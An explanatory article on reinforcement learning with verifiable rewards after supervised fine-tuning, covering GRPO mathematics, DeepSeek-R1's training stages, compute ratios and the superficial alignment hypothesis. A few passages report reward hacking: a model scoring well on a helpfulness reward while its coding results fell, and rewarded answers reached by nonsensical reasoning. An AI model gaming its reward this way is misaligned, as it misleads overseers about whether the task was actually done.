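# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a training stage after supervised fine-tuning

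## Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own attempts at problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to a question, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more probable. Developers of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, mostly use RLVR late in training, after pretraining on a very large body of text and usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example solutions. According to a common account, pretraining gives the model its competence, SFT teaches it how to lay out a solution, and only RLVR trains it to make the solution correct. Researchers have tested parts of this account on language models, and in 2026 some extended it to models that generate video.

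### One problem in three stages

In a school worksheet problem, a baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 45. How many rolls are left? The answer is 27.

In pretraining, the model receives text from sources such as web pages and books, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At every position, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, to make the actual next token more probable. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a pretraining run on 14.8 trillion tokens. The baker's problem may not appear in that text, but many similar problems will, some with solutions, not all of them correct. Nothing in pretraining checks the arithmetic. The resulting model, called a base model, might continue the baker's problem with a solution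 or with another exercise, as a worksheet would.

In SFT, the model receives the problem together with a solution to imitate: 6 × 12 = 72, 72 − 45 = 27, answer 27. The score is again the probability the model gives to each next token, now in the solution. For a reasoning model, the example includes a reasoning trace, the intermediate steps before the final answer. A trace can be elaborate even for a simple sum. In *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the example answer for 5 + 4 talks through the addition, then restates the question, numbers a step and puts the 9 in a box. After SFT, a model given the baker's problem will normally try to solve it, using the layout of the examples.

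The example solutions may come from people or from another model, usually a stronger one. Training on another model's outputs or output probabilities is called distillation. Guo and colleagues distilled their large model into six smaller ones using about 800,000 examples.

In RLVR, the model receives only the problem. It samples several complete outputs, called rollouts, and a program or rule called a verifier checks each one and returns a reward. Suppose the model samples four rollouts. The first multiplies 6 by 12, subtracts 45 and answers 27. The second makes a mistake in the subtraction and answers 37. The third gets 62 for the product and answers 17. The fourth adds 6 and 12, subtracts the sum from 45 and also answers 27. The verifier checks the final number in each and returns 1, 0, 0 and 1. Training then makes the rewarded rollouts more probable and the others less probable. It often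 uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares rollouts for the same prompt.

The last rollout earned full reward even though its reasoning made no sense, because this kind of verifier checks only whether the final answer is correct. Guo and colleagues rewarded mathematics this way, giving 1 for a final answer that matched the reference and 0 for any other. They left proofs, which have no final number to compare, out of the training data because their correctness is hard to determine. Training on many problems should remove errors as crude as subtracting 18 from 45, which will fail on the next baker's problem, but subtler errors are more likely to survive.

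The four rollouts also serve to explain the measure that much of the research relies on. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 5*, of his course on these methods, gives the usual estimate for a single problem, from n attempts of which c are correct:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all wrong. With four attempts and two correct answers, pass@1 is 1/2, pass@2 is 5/6 and pass@3 is 1. The model's score is the average over a set of problems. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model answers correctly in one try, while pass@k for a large k measures how many problems it can solve given enough tries. Both count the nonsensical 27 as a success because the verifier accepts it.

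### Rewards from people and rewards from programs

When reinforcement learning became a standard part of training chatbots, the rewards came from human judgement. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps used to train OpenAI's InstructGPT. First, contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned the base model GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked competing outputs for 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that predicts which output a person would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to raise the fine-tuned model's score from the reward model. The contractors preferred the outputs of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) to those of the original GPT-3,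 which had 175 billion.

A reward model suits requests with no definitive answer. Lambert gives the example of explaining opportunity cost, where a good score has to reflect clarity and completeness. Summing the primes below 20 doesn't require this kind of judgement, because a program can compare the answer with 77. A reward model only approximates what people want, and optimisation tends to push a model towards answers where the approximation is wrong. This leads to reward hacking, in which the model scores well on the reward without doing the intended task. For example, when Guo and colleagues trained a model against a reward model for helpfulness, the reward rose while the model's results on competitive programming problems fell.

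In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (November 2024) kept the objective used in reinforcement learning with a reward model, but replaced the reward model with a verification function that gave 10 points for a correct output and zero otherwise. They named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and cited earlier work that had used the same idea for mathematics alone. Their pipeline applied supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), then RLVR. DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Half of the 29,946 verifiable prompts were mathematics problems, and the other half were instructions with a checkable constraint, for example on the number of words. For school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K dataset, the verifier extracted the final number and compared it with the reference answer.

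The gains from RLVR were modest. On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 76.2% after SFT, 84.3% after DPO and 87.6% after RLVR. Its average over the whole test suite rose by 4.1 points with DPO and by 0.4 with RLVR. The 70-billion-parameter model's average did not change with RLVR.

### DeepSeek-R1's sequence of stages

DeepSeek-R1, which appeared in January 2025, made reinforcement learning the central part of training instead of a final step. Guo and colleagues first trained a variant, R1-Zero, without SFT. They prompted DeepSeek's base model with a short template to reason and then answer, and trained it with rule-based rewards for 10,400 steps. Its pass@1 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

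R1 itself went through SFT twice and reinforcement learning twice. The paper's scores below are for AIME 2024 and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about its output. Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 are intermediate models.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RLVR on the base model | 77.9 | 46.6 |
| Dev1 | SFT of the base model on a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 71.7 |
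| Dev2 | RLVR on Dev1, plus a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0 | 72.0 |
| Dev3 | SFT of the base model on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on Dev3, with both rule-based and preference rewards | 79.8 | 83.3 |

The SFT that produced Dev1 was a cold start, a short round of fine-tuning that prepares a model for reinforcement learning. To make its examples, the team kept R1-Zero rollouts with correct answers and readable formatting, and then human annotators and another DeepSeek model rewrote them in a more conversational style. For Dev3, the team went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on a much larger set. About 600,000 of those examples were reasoning samples from the model that had already been through reinforcement learning, again filtered for correctness. The last stage ran for 1,700 steps and used preference rewards only in the final 400,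 because longer training against them risked reward hacking.

The sequence of stages makes it hard to credit any one of them with the result. Dev3 reached 78.1% on AIME without undergoing reinforcement learning itself, but it learned from traces that were generated by a model trained with reinforcement learning and then filtered for correctness. Guo and colleagues also say that the base model's pretraining data contained a large amount of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models.

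### The growth of the last stage

DeepSeek used little compute for reinforcement learning by later standards. In a December 2026 lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) compared three models by GPU-hours (one processor running for one hour).

| Model | Pretraining, GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, GPU-hours | Ratio to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
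| Beam (October 2026) | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | more than 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | about 0.11 million (estimate) | about 0.44 million | about 4 times (estimate) |

DeepSeek's own reports support the figures in its row. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining the base model. Guo and colleagues give 101,000 for R1-Zero and 41,000 for R1, which add up to Lambert's 0.14 million. They list another 5,000 for creating the fine-tuning data. Including R1-Zero seems fair, since R1's first examples came from it. Without R1-Zero, the share drops to about 1.5%.

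On 16 October 2026, Reflection AI released the weights of Beam, its first open model, which has 501 billion parameters (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). Lambert works out Beam's row from the number of processors and the length of each run. Pretraining used 6,144 processors for just under four weeks, and reinforcement learning then used about 10,500 for four weeks and produced more than 100 million rollouts. The row for Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, is less certain because the company gave the length of its pretraining run but not the number of processors.

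Counting GPU-hours overstates reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic in training. Much of the time goes on sampling rollouts, which a model must generate one token at a time, whereas pretraining can process all the tokens of a passage at once. Processors therefore perform fewer operations per hour while sampling. According to Lambert's *Lecture 5*, the processors that updated the weights of Olmo 3, an open model he helped build, sat idle about 75% of the time during reinforcement learning.

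Not all of this computing is RLVR in the strict sense. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, points out that developers now rely heavily on language models as graders where no exact check exists, and that the tasks have become much longer. In one day of a production run at Microsoft AI, the median rollout took 7 minutes for mathematics and science and 93 minutes for software engineering. The baker's problem illustrates how the method works, but it is not typical of the tasks that use most of the processor time.

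### The account as four premises

Developers still describe the division of labour in much the same terms. In its report on MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) credits the early stages with "broad predictive competence and knowledge" and says that reinforcement learning teaches the model to reason and respond. Those early stages include mid-training on selected text, which many developers now place between pretraining and SFT. Mid-training data often contains reasoning traces, and Lambert doubts that any base model with little ability to reason step by step still exists. This makes the first two stages harder to tell apart, but the account is still definite enough to test. It rests on four premises.

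1. Pretraining supplies the competence. If so, a base model should already be able to reach most of the solutions that later training makes reliable, and its pass@k should show this when k is large.
2. SFT mainly teaches format: the layout, markers and style of a solution. If so, it should matter little whether the example solutions are correct.
3. RLVR optimises correctness. In practice it has never done only that. R1-Zero's reward gave the same weight to putting the reasoning between the right markers as to getting the answer right, and half of the verifiable prompts in Tülu 3 tested obedience to stated constraints.
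4. The same division holds for video, as the authors of VideoRLVR proposed in May 2026. A video generator turns noise into frames and writes no final number, so a verifier has to find the answer in the pictures.

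## What each training stage optimises

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and RLVR both make some outputs more probable, using nearly the same calculation. They differ mainly in where the outputs come from and how much weight each one gets. Pretraining applies the SFT loss to ordinary text, so it needs no separate formula.

### The SFT loss

SFT adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y^*|}\log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_{<t})\right]$$

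Here x is a problem, y* is its example solution, D is the dataset of such pairs, 𝔼 is the average over D, and θ is the model's weights. The term inside the logarithm is the probability the model assigns to the next token of the example, given the problem and the example's earlier tokens. Adding up the logarithms gives the logarithm of the probability of the whole solution, π_θ(y*|x). The loss reaches zero only if the model assigns probability 1 to every token of every example.

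This formula doesn't depend on what the model would write by itself. If the model tends to get 6 × 12 wrong in the baker's problem, its low probability for 72 raises the loss, but it still makes the next prediction from text containing 72. The model never has to continue from its own mistake, and training never checks the answer it would have reached. If an example contained a wrong answer, the formula would train the model to reproduce it just as it would a correct one.

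The final answer also has little influence on the SFT loss. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the DeepSeek report that introduced GRPO, writes several training methods in a common form where a coefficient multiplies each token's gradient. For SFT the coefficient is 1 for every token, so a two-token answer in a 1,000-token trace supplies two of the thousand terms. Raising the probability of the token 27 from 50% to 90% lowers the loss by 0.59. Raising the probability of a hundred connecting words from 90% to a little over 90.5% each lowers it by the same amount.

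This is a reason to expect SFT to pick up layout and style readily. SFT can still teach correctness, because a trace contains many intermediate results, and once those are right, the final answer usually follows from the line before it.

### The RLVR objective and its gradient

For a single problem x, Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026), in *DÉJÀQ*, write the RLVR objective, which training maximises, as

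$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The output y is now a rollout from the model in training, and r(x, y) is 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise. The first term is therefore the probability p that the model solves the problem, which is its pass@1. The second term penalises drift from a reference model π_ref, usually the model at the start of reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift as the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over the trained model's outputs. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and the constant β sets the weight of the penalty.

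If the model could adopt any probabilities at all, the best choice for this objective would be

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

At the optimum, the probability of any correct output relative to any wrong one would rise by the same factor, about 22,000 for β = 0.1. The correct outputs would keep their proportions to one another, so the nonsensical route to 27 would stay as common relative to the sound one as before. In practice these proportions can shift, because training stops short of the optimum and weight updates for one problem affect the others.

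To raise p, training needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights increases p fastest. Leaving the penalty aside,

$$p = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\, r(x,y) \qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla p = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The sum runs over every possible output, far too many to list. But the derivative of a logarithm is ∇log π = ∇π/π, which means that ∇π = π ∇log π. Substituting this gives

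$$\nabla p = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\, r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

This is an average over the model's own outputs, so a few rollouts can estimate it. The verifier only supplies a number, so any program that returns one can be used. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, take this derivation from Ronald Williams's 1992 REINFORCE algorithm and stress that the result is close to supervised learning. An SFT step on an example follows ∇log π_θ(y*|x), and a policy-gradient step follows the same kind of vector for a rollout, multiplied by the rollout's reward.

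Wrong rollouts contribute nothing to the formula because their reward is zero. Subtracting a fixed number b from every reward gives them the weight −b and usually makes the estimate less noisy. This doesn't change the average gradient, because the average of ∇log π is the gradient of the total probability. The total probability is always 1, so its gradient is zero.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

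Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm before GRPO, trains a second network to predict the reward and uses its predictions as the baseline. That network is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* replaced it with the average of the group. For each problem, GRPO samples G rollouts and gives rollout i the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

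Suppose the model tries the baker's problem eight times and answers 27 twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, apart from rounding. Dividing by the sample standard deviation instead, as *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) does in a similar example, would give +1.62 and −0.54.

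With rewards of this kind, a correct rollout's advantage is the square root of the ratio of wrong rollouts to right ones. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that this advantage is large when successes are rare. A single correct rollout out of eight gets +2.65, whether the model reached the answer by reasoning or by chance.

Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If a rollout multiplies correctly but then subtracts incorrectly, the tokens in "6 × 12 = 72" also get an advantage of −0.58. GRPO still reinforces correct multiplication on average, because it appears more often in rollouts that reach the right answer. In SFT, the answer supplies only a couple of the thousand terms in the loss, while in GRPO it determines the sign and size of every term.

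Sampling is expensive, so developers often make several updates from one batch of rollouts. The model then drifts away from the version that produced them, and GRPO borrows a correction and a safeguard from PPO. For token t of rollout i, it computes

$$\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\Big)$$

GRPO averages this quantity over the tokens of each rollout and then over the rollouts in the group, and subtracts the same KL penalty as in the RLVR objective. Training maximises the result, averaged over problems. The ratio ρ is the probability of a token under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that sampled it. It starts at 1. With ε = 0.2, a token in a correct rollout that began at 50% stops gaining from the update once it passes 60%. A token in a wrong rollout stops losing once it falls below 40%. With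 only one update per batch, as in DeepSeek's own run, the ratio is still 1 when training computes the gradient, and the clip has no effect.

A trained reward model scored the rollouts in that run, so the run was not strictly RLVR. The algorithm can use rewards from either a reward model or a verifier.

### Groups that carry no signal

If all the rollouts in a group are right, or all are wrong, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the chance that a group contains both outcomes is

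$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Probability of a correct rollout | Useful groups, G = 8 | Useful groups, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% |
| 25% | 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 34% | 56% |

The formula applies to each problem separately. If a model always solves a quarter of the problems and never solves the rest, its average success rate is 25%, but it produces no useful groups. In real runs the useful share is well below the best cases in the table. Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with groups of eight, and 45.8% of the groups over the whole run contained both outcomes. They then used a short trial run to find problems that were moving from "always wrong" to "sometimes right", and sampled those more often. The useful share rose to 60.7%, and accuracy on the test problems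 rose from 37.7% to 39.5%. The trial and its evaluations used 14.7% as many rollouts as the main run.

The weights can still change when the advantage is zero. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that the KL penalty has its own gradient. A group without useful rewards can therefore still move the model back towards the reference, though it adds no information about how to solve the problem.

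Davis and Recht conclude that the starting model must already succeed some of the time, and no refinement of the policy gradient removes this requirement. SFT may help the model meet it, a role that has little to do with format. If a few thousand examples raise the success rate on a class of problems from 1% to 25%, the share of groups of eight that are useful to RLVR rises from 8% to 90%.

### Fine-tuning on the model's own verified answers

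Developers can also take SFT examples from the model itself. They sample several answers, discard those the verifier rejects, fine-tune on the rest and repeat. This procedure, called rejection sampling, uses the SFT loss throughout and is also a simple form of reinforcement learning. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, wrong rollouts contribute nothing to the policy gradient, and each correct one contributes its SFT gradient. On this view, the distinction between SFT as imitation and RLVR as optimising correctness comes mostly from how developers choose the training data rather than from the loss function.

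Davis and Recht show that plain policy gradient, rejection sampling and GRPO all increase the probability of a correct answer, but on different scales. The scale determines how much weight training gives to problems of a given difficulty.

| Method | Quantity it maximises | Weight at p = 1% | Weight at p = 25% | Weight at p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | approximately log p | 100 | 4 | 1 |
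| GRPO | approximately 2 arcsin √p | 10 | 2.3 | 10 |

These weights apply when there are very many rollouts per problem. With only eight, rejection sampling's weight at a 1% success rate is about 8, because most groups contain no correct answers to train on. All three quantities are highest when the model always answers correctly, and Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer another scale to p itself.

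*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) disagrees and argues for the logarithm. Its method, MaxRL, outperformed existing methods on every model and task tested. One attraction of the logarithm is its relation to pass@k, which *RL2ML* (2026) spells out:

$$\nabla\log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$$

Plain policy gradient optimises only pass@1, the chance of solving a problem in one try. The logarithmic objective also includes the chance of solving it at least once in two tries, in three, and so on. As *RL2ML* states it, the MaxRL estimator averages the gradients of the correct rollouts and ignores the wrong ones. Davis and Recht analyse the same estimator under the name rejection sampling. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers is therefore a legitimate form of reinforcement learning.

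This argument leaves two practical differences between GRPO and ordinary SFT. GRPO keeps drawing fresh samples from the current model, and it learns from failures.

*DeepSeekMath* shows the effect of fresh samples in an experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. One version trained on correct answers sampled once from the initial SFT model, and another on correct answers sampled from the current model throughout training. The two performed equally well early on, when the current model was still almost identical to the initial one, but the second performed clearly better later. One explanation, from *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), is that training only on successes pulls a model towards the distribution they came from, which limits progress until new answers are sampled.

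GRPO did better still in the same experiment, but it also used a reward model where the other two versions used a rule, so the comparison can't isolate the value of failures. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used the same verifier for every method, sampled four answers per problem, and averaged accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
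|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Rejection sampling | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| Rejection sampling with ratio and clip | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Plain policy gradient, rewards +1 and −1 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Rejection sampling with GRPO's ratio and clip came within a point of GRPO on both models. It learned faster over the first 100 to 200 iterations, but then its outputs lost variety and GRPO overtook it. The plain policy gradient learned from failures, but on the Llama model it did worse than either form of rejection sampling. Xiong and colleagues attributed much of this weakness to problems where every rollout was wrong. Without a baseline, each of those rollouts lowers the probability of a wrong answer without indicating a better one. GRPO gives such groups zero advantage, which accounted for most of its lead over the plain policy gradient. Dividing by the standard deviation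 contributed little.

Training on failures can nevertheless be very effective. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen models on only their wrong answers. This improved pass@k over the starting model at every k up to 256, and often matched or exceeded GRPO. Training on only right answers raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k at high k. It probably matters that both models were already strong at mathematics, because penalising a wrong answer shifts probability to alternatives according to how likely the model already was to produce them. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found the two kinds of signal about equally effective for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, but training on right answers was more reliable in domains where the model was weak.

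Real pipelines often combine features of these methods. The reasoning examples for DeepSeek-R1's Dev3 were verified successes, as in rejection sampling, but they came from another model.

### SFT as reinforcement learning with a single rewarded answer

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, start from the opposite end and rewrite ordinary SFT as reinforcement learning. Its gradient equals

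$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

averaged over the dataset. The fraction acts as the reward. It is zero for every output except an exact copy of the example, including other correct solutions, and for the copy it is one divided by the copy's probability. Wu and colleagues argue that this division gives far too much weight to examples the model finds unlikely, and that this makes training unstable and hurts generalisation. Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies the loss on each token by the token's current probability.

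A model computes each token's probability from a numerical score, which fine-tuning raises for the tokens in the training examples. Under supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the gradient on that score has a magnitude of 0.99 for a token with 1% probability and 0.10 for a token with 90% probability. Under dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), the magnitudes are 0.0099 and 0.09. DFT therefore has little effect on tokens with very low probability and most strongly reinforces those with a probability near 50%.

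Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 examples, and its average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 15.9 to 18.0 with SFT and to 31.6 with DFT. On the olympiad problems, SFT lowered the score from 15.9 to 12.6. SFT did better on factual questions, where it raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%. DFT reduced it to 30.1%, as one would expect of a method that gives less weight to whatever the model doesn't already know.

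The theory behind DFT is weaker than its results. Under SFT, the gradient on a token's logit never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so dividing by a tiny probability does not make it explode. The derivation also concerns the probability of a whole solution, but when Wu and colleagues applied the correction at that level, the average was 15.8, slightly below the untrained model's. Only the token-by-token version, which they adopted for numerical stability, produced the large gain.

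Another test suggests that DFT's reweighting can more than make up for the lack of fresh samples and failures, at least for one small model. Wu and colleagues sampled four answers per question from the same base model and kept about 140,000 correct ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on this fixed set scored 24.0 and DFT scored 35.4, compared with 32.0 for GRPO.

### Two mathematical models of the stages

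*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies a case where the training data contain good reasoning, but only rarely. The task is to multiply a row of d numbers, each +1 or −1. Some training answers are long and list the running products, while the others give only the result. Learning to give the result in one step seems to require a number of examples that grows exponentially with d. Learning the long version is easy, since each step is a single multiplication. SFT counts here as part of the first stage, because it uses the same next-token loss as pretraining.

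The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on rows of 50 numbers, with long answers making up 25% of the data. After more than ten million examples, the models still did no better than chance when they always chose the most probable token. They had learned the long method, though, and when sampled at random they wrote a long, correct answer about a quarter of the time and a short guess otherwise, for an accuracy of about 62.5%.

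Choosing the most probable token hides this ability when the share of long answers, q, is less than one third. Every long answer begins with the first number in the row, and so do half of the short ones. After that token, continuing has weight q and stopping has weight (1 − q)/2, so the model stops if the second weight is larger.

Reinforcement learning then increases the share of long answers. Long answers are always correct and short ones are correct only half the time, so each round of fine-tuning on correct outputs doubles the odds of a long answer. If 25% of answers are long at the start, one round raises the share to 40%, which is past the threshold; passing it from 1% takes six rounds. Tsilivis and colleagues prove this for a simplified model built from linear predictors, with a verifier that checks the whole chain of products. The training needed grows only polynomially with d, provided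 that long answers are not exponentially rare.

Similar behaviour appeared in a real language model. Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned on GSM8K with reasoning in only 5% of the examples, levelled off below a version trained with reasoning in all of them. GRPO quickly closed the gap, then improved the model further, with solutions unlike those in the fine-tuning data. However, on the hardest multiplication task, with seven-digit numbers and long answers in 10% of the examples, the model never learned the long method in the first stage, so reinforcement learning could not amplify it.

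This fits the premise that earlier training supplies the competence, but format and correctness are not cleanly separate in the parity task, because reinforcement learning makes the model correct by changing how it lays out its answer.

Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, examine an ability that is absent from the SFT examples. They represent reasoning as a search through a graph. W branches lead from a fork to different end points, only one of which is the target. Each branch is a chain of K sections, each made of two points joined by L parallel edges. The model chooses its next edge based only on its current edge and direction. After pretraining, it picks among the available edges at random.

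SFT trains only on shortest paths to the target. Wei and Kim prove that it teaches the model to keep going forward but doesn't change its behaviour on the way back, because no example goes back. When the model retreats from a dead end in a wrong branch, it has one edge that leads out and L edges that lead back in at the near end of each section. If it takes one of the L edges, it goes forward to the dead end again, as it was trained to do. Its expected search time grows in proportion to W × L^K. The RLVR model learns to keep retreating until it reaches the fork, and its search time grows in proportion to W × K. In Wei and Kim's simulation, with W and K at 15 and L at 5, the RLVR model needed about 900 steps. For the SFT model, the factor L^K alone is about 30 billion.

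The size of this gap depends on the assumptions. A search program that stops the model from using the same edge twice in the same direction reduces the SFT model's time to the order of W × K × L. The reward also penalises every step. In this graph, even aimless wandering eventually reaches the target, so the reward for reaching it is the same for every rollout and all the learning comes from the penalty. The theorem is therefore about learning to search quickly when correctness is already guaranteed.

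Wei and Kim also prove that a base model fine-tuned on the RLVR model's traces, which include wrong branches and backtracking, searches as efficiently as the RLVR model. The earlier result therefore doesn't count against the SFT loss itself.

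## Does supervised fine-tuning mainly teach format?

The answer depends partly on what counts as format, because researchers use the word for three things. Answer markers show the verifier where to find the final answer, like a box around the 27 in the baker's problem. Style is the wording and layout of a solution, such as numbered steps or a friendly opening sentence. Structure is the order of the reasoning steps, whether the model checks a result, and whether it goes back after a mistake.

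A solution to the baker's problem can use a different marker or style and still reach 27, but its structure has more influence on the answer. Adding 27 to 45 as a check can reveal a slip in the subtraction, while a trace that uses the product before working it out will probably go wrong. If structure counts as format, SFT can teach format and improve a model's reasoning at the same time.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

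The claim that fine-tuning mostly teaches format comes from research on chatbots. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". The paper called this the superficial alignment hypothesis, where alignment means fitting a model to its tasks and users. The hypothesis implies that a small set of examples should be enough for fine-tuning.

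To test this, the researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, without any reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from community websites and wrote most of the others themselves, keeping the questions varied and the style of the answers uniform. Crowd workers then compared the model's responses to 300 prompts with those of other chatbots. They judged the model's responses at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%.

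The prompts included requests for parenting advice and recipes, where good organisation makes an answer much better. Preferences are a poor guide when an answer is either right or wrong. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 solutions from GSM8K. On GSM8K's test questions, the LIMA copy scored 14.7% and the GSM8K copy scored 46.5%. GPT-4o then compared the two sets of responses, using the judging prompt from *LIMA*. It preferred the LIMA copy's response in 84.4% of cases and the GSM8K copy's in 0.24%.

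Researchers have since applied the hypothesis to reasoning models. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a model that matched OpenAI's o1-preview after SFT on only 1,000 examples, and explains that this training "teaches the model to format its existing reasoning ability". Needing so few examples suggests that the model already had much of the ability. But long reasoning traces demonstrate more than format. They also show when to check a result and how to abandon a failed approach, which the model may rarely have done before SFT.

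### Beyond the first hundred examples

If SFT taught only format, its benefits should run out quickly. Raghavendra and colleagues looked at the wrong answers of Llama-3 8B before fine-tuning and after 100, 1,000 and about 7,500 GSM8K examples, and had GPT-4o label the errors. Format errors levelled off after 100 examples, while errors of reasoning and calculation kept falling up to the full set. Across several Llama and Mistral models, accuracy P grew roughly as a power of the number of examples D:

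$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Within the range they tested, each doubling of the data therefore multiplied accuracy by about the same factor, 2^(1/b).

SFT also added some knowledge. Fine-tuning Llama-3 8B on 100 news events from after its pretraining cutoff raised its accuracy from 12% to 37% on questions that needed one further step of reasoning. In a copy that had already been through SFT on multi-step questions, accuracy rose from 27% to 55%.

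A long climb in accuracy need not mean that SFT adds much information, however. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, restate the hypothesis in terms of program length:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program P that reaches a score of δ on task T, given access to the model's weights θ. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the weights. In these terms, the hypothesis is that pretraining lets short programs reach high scores on many complex tasks.

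No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs that worked. With models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, programs of 151 kilobytes or less were enough for strong performance on some tasks. Reaching a model's best performance straight after pretraining typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. Post-training shortened the program needed for the same performance by several orders of magnitude.

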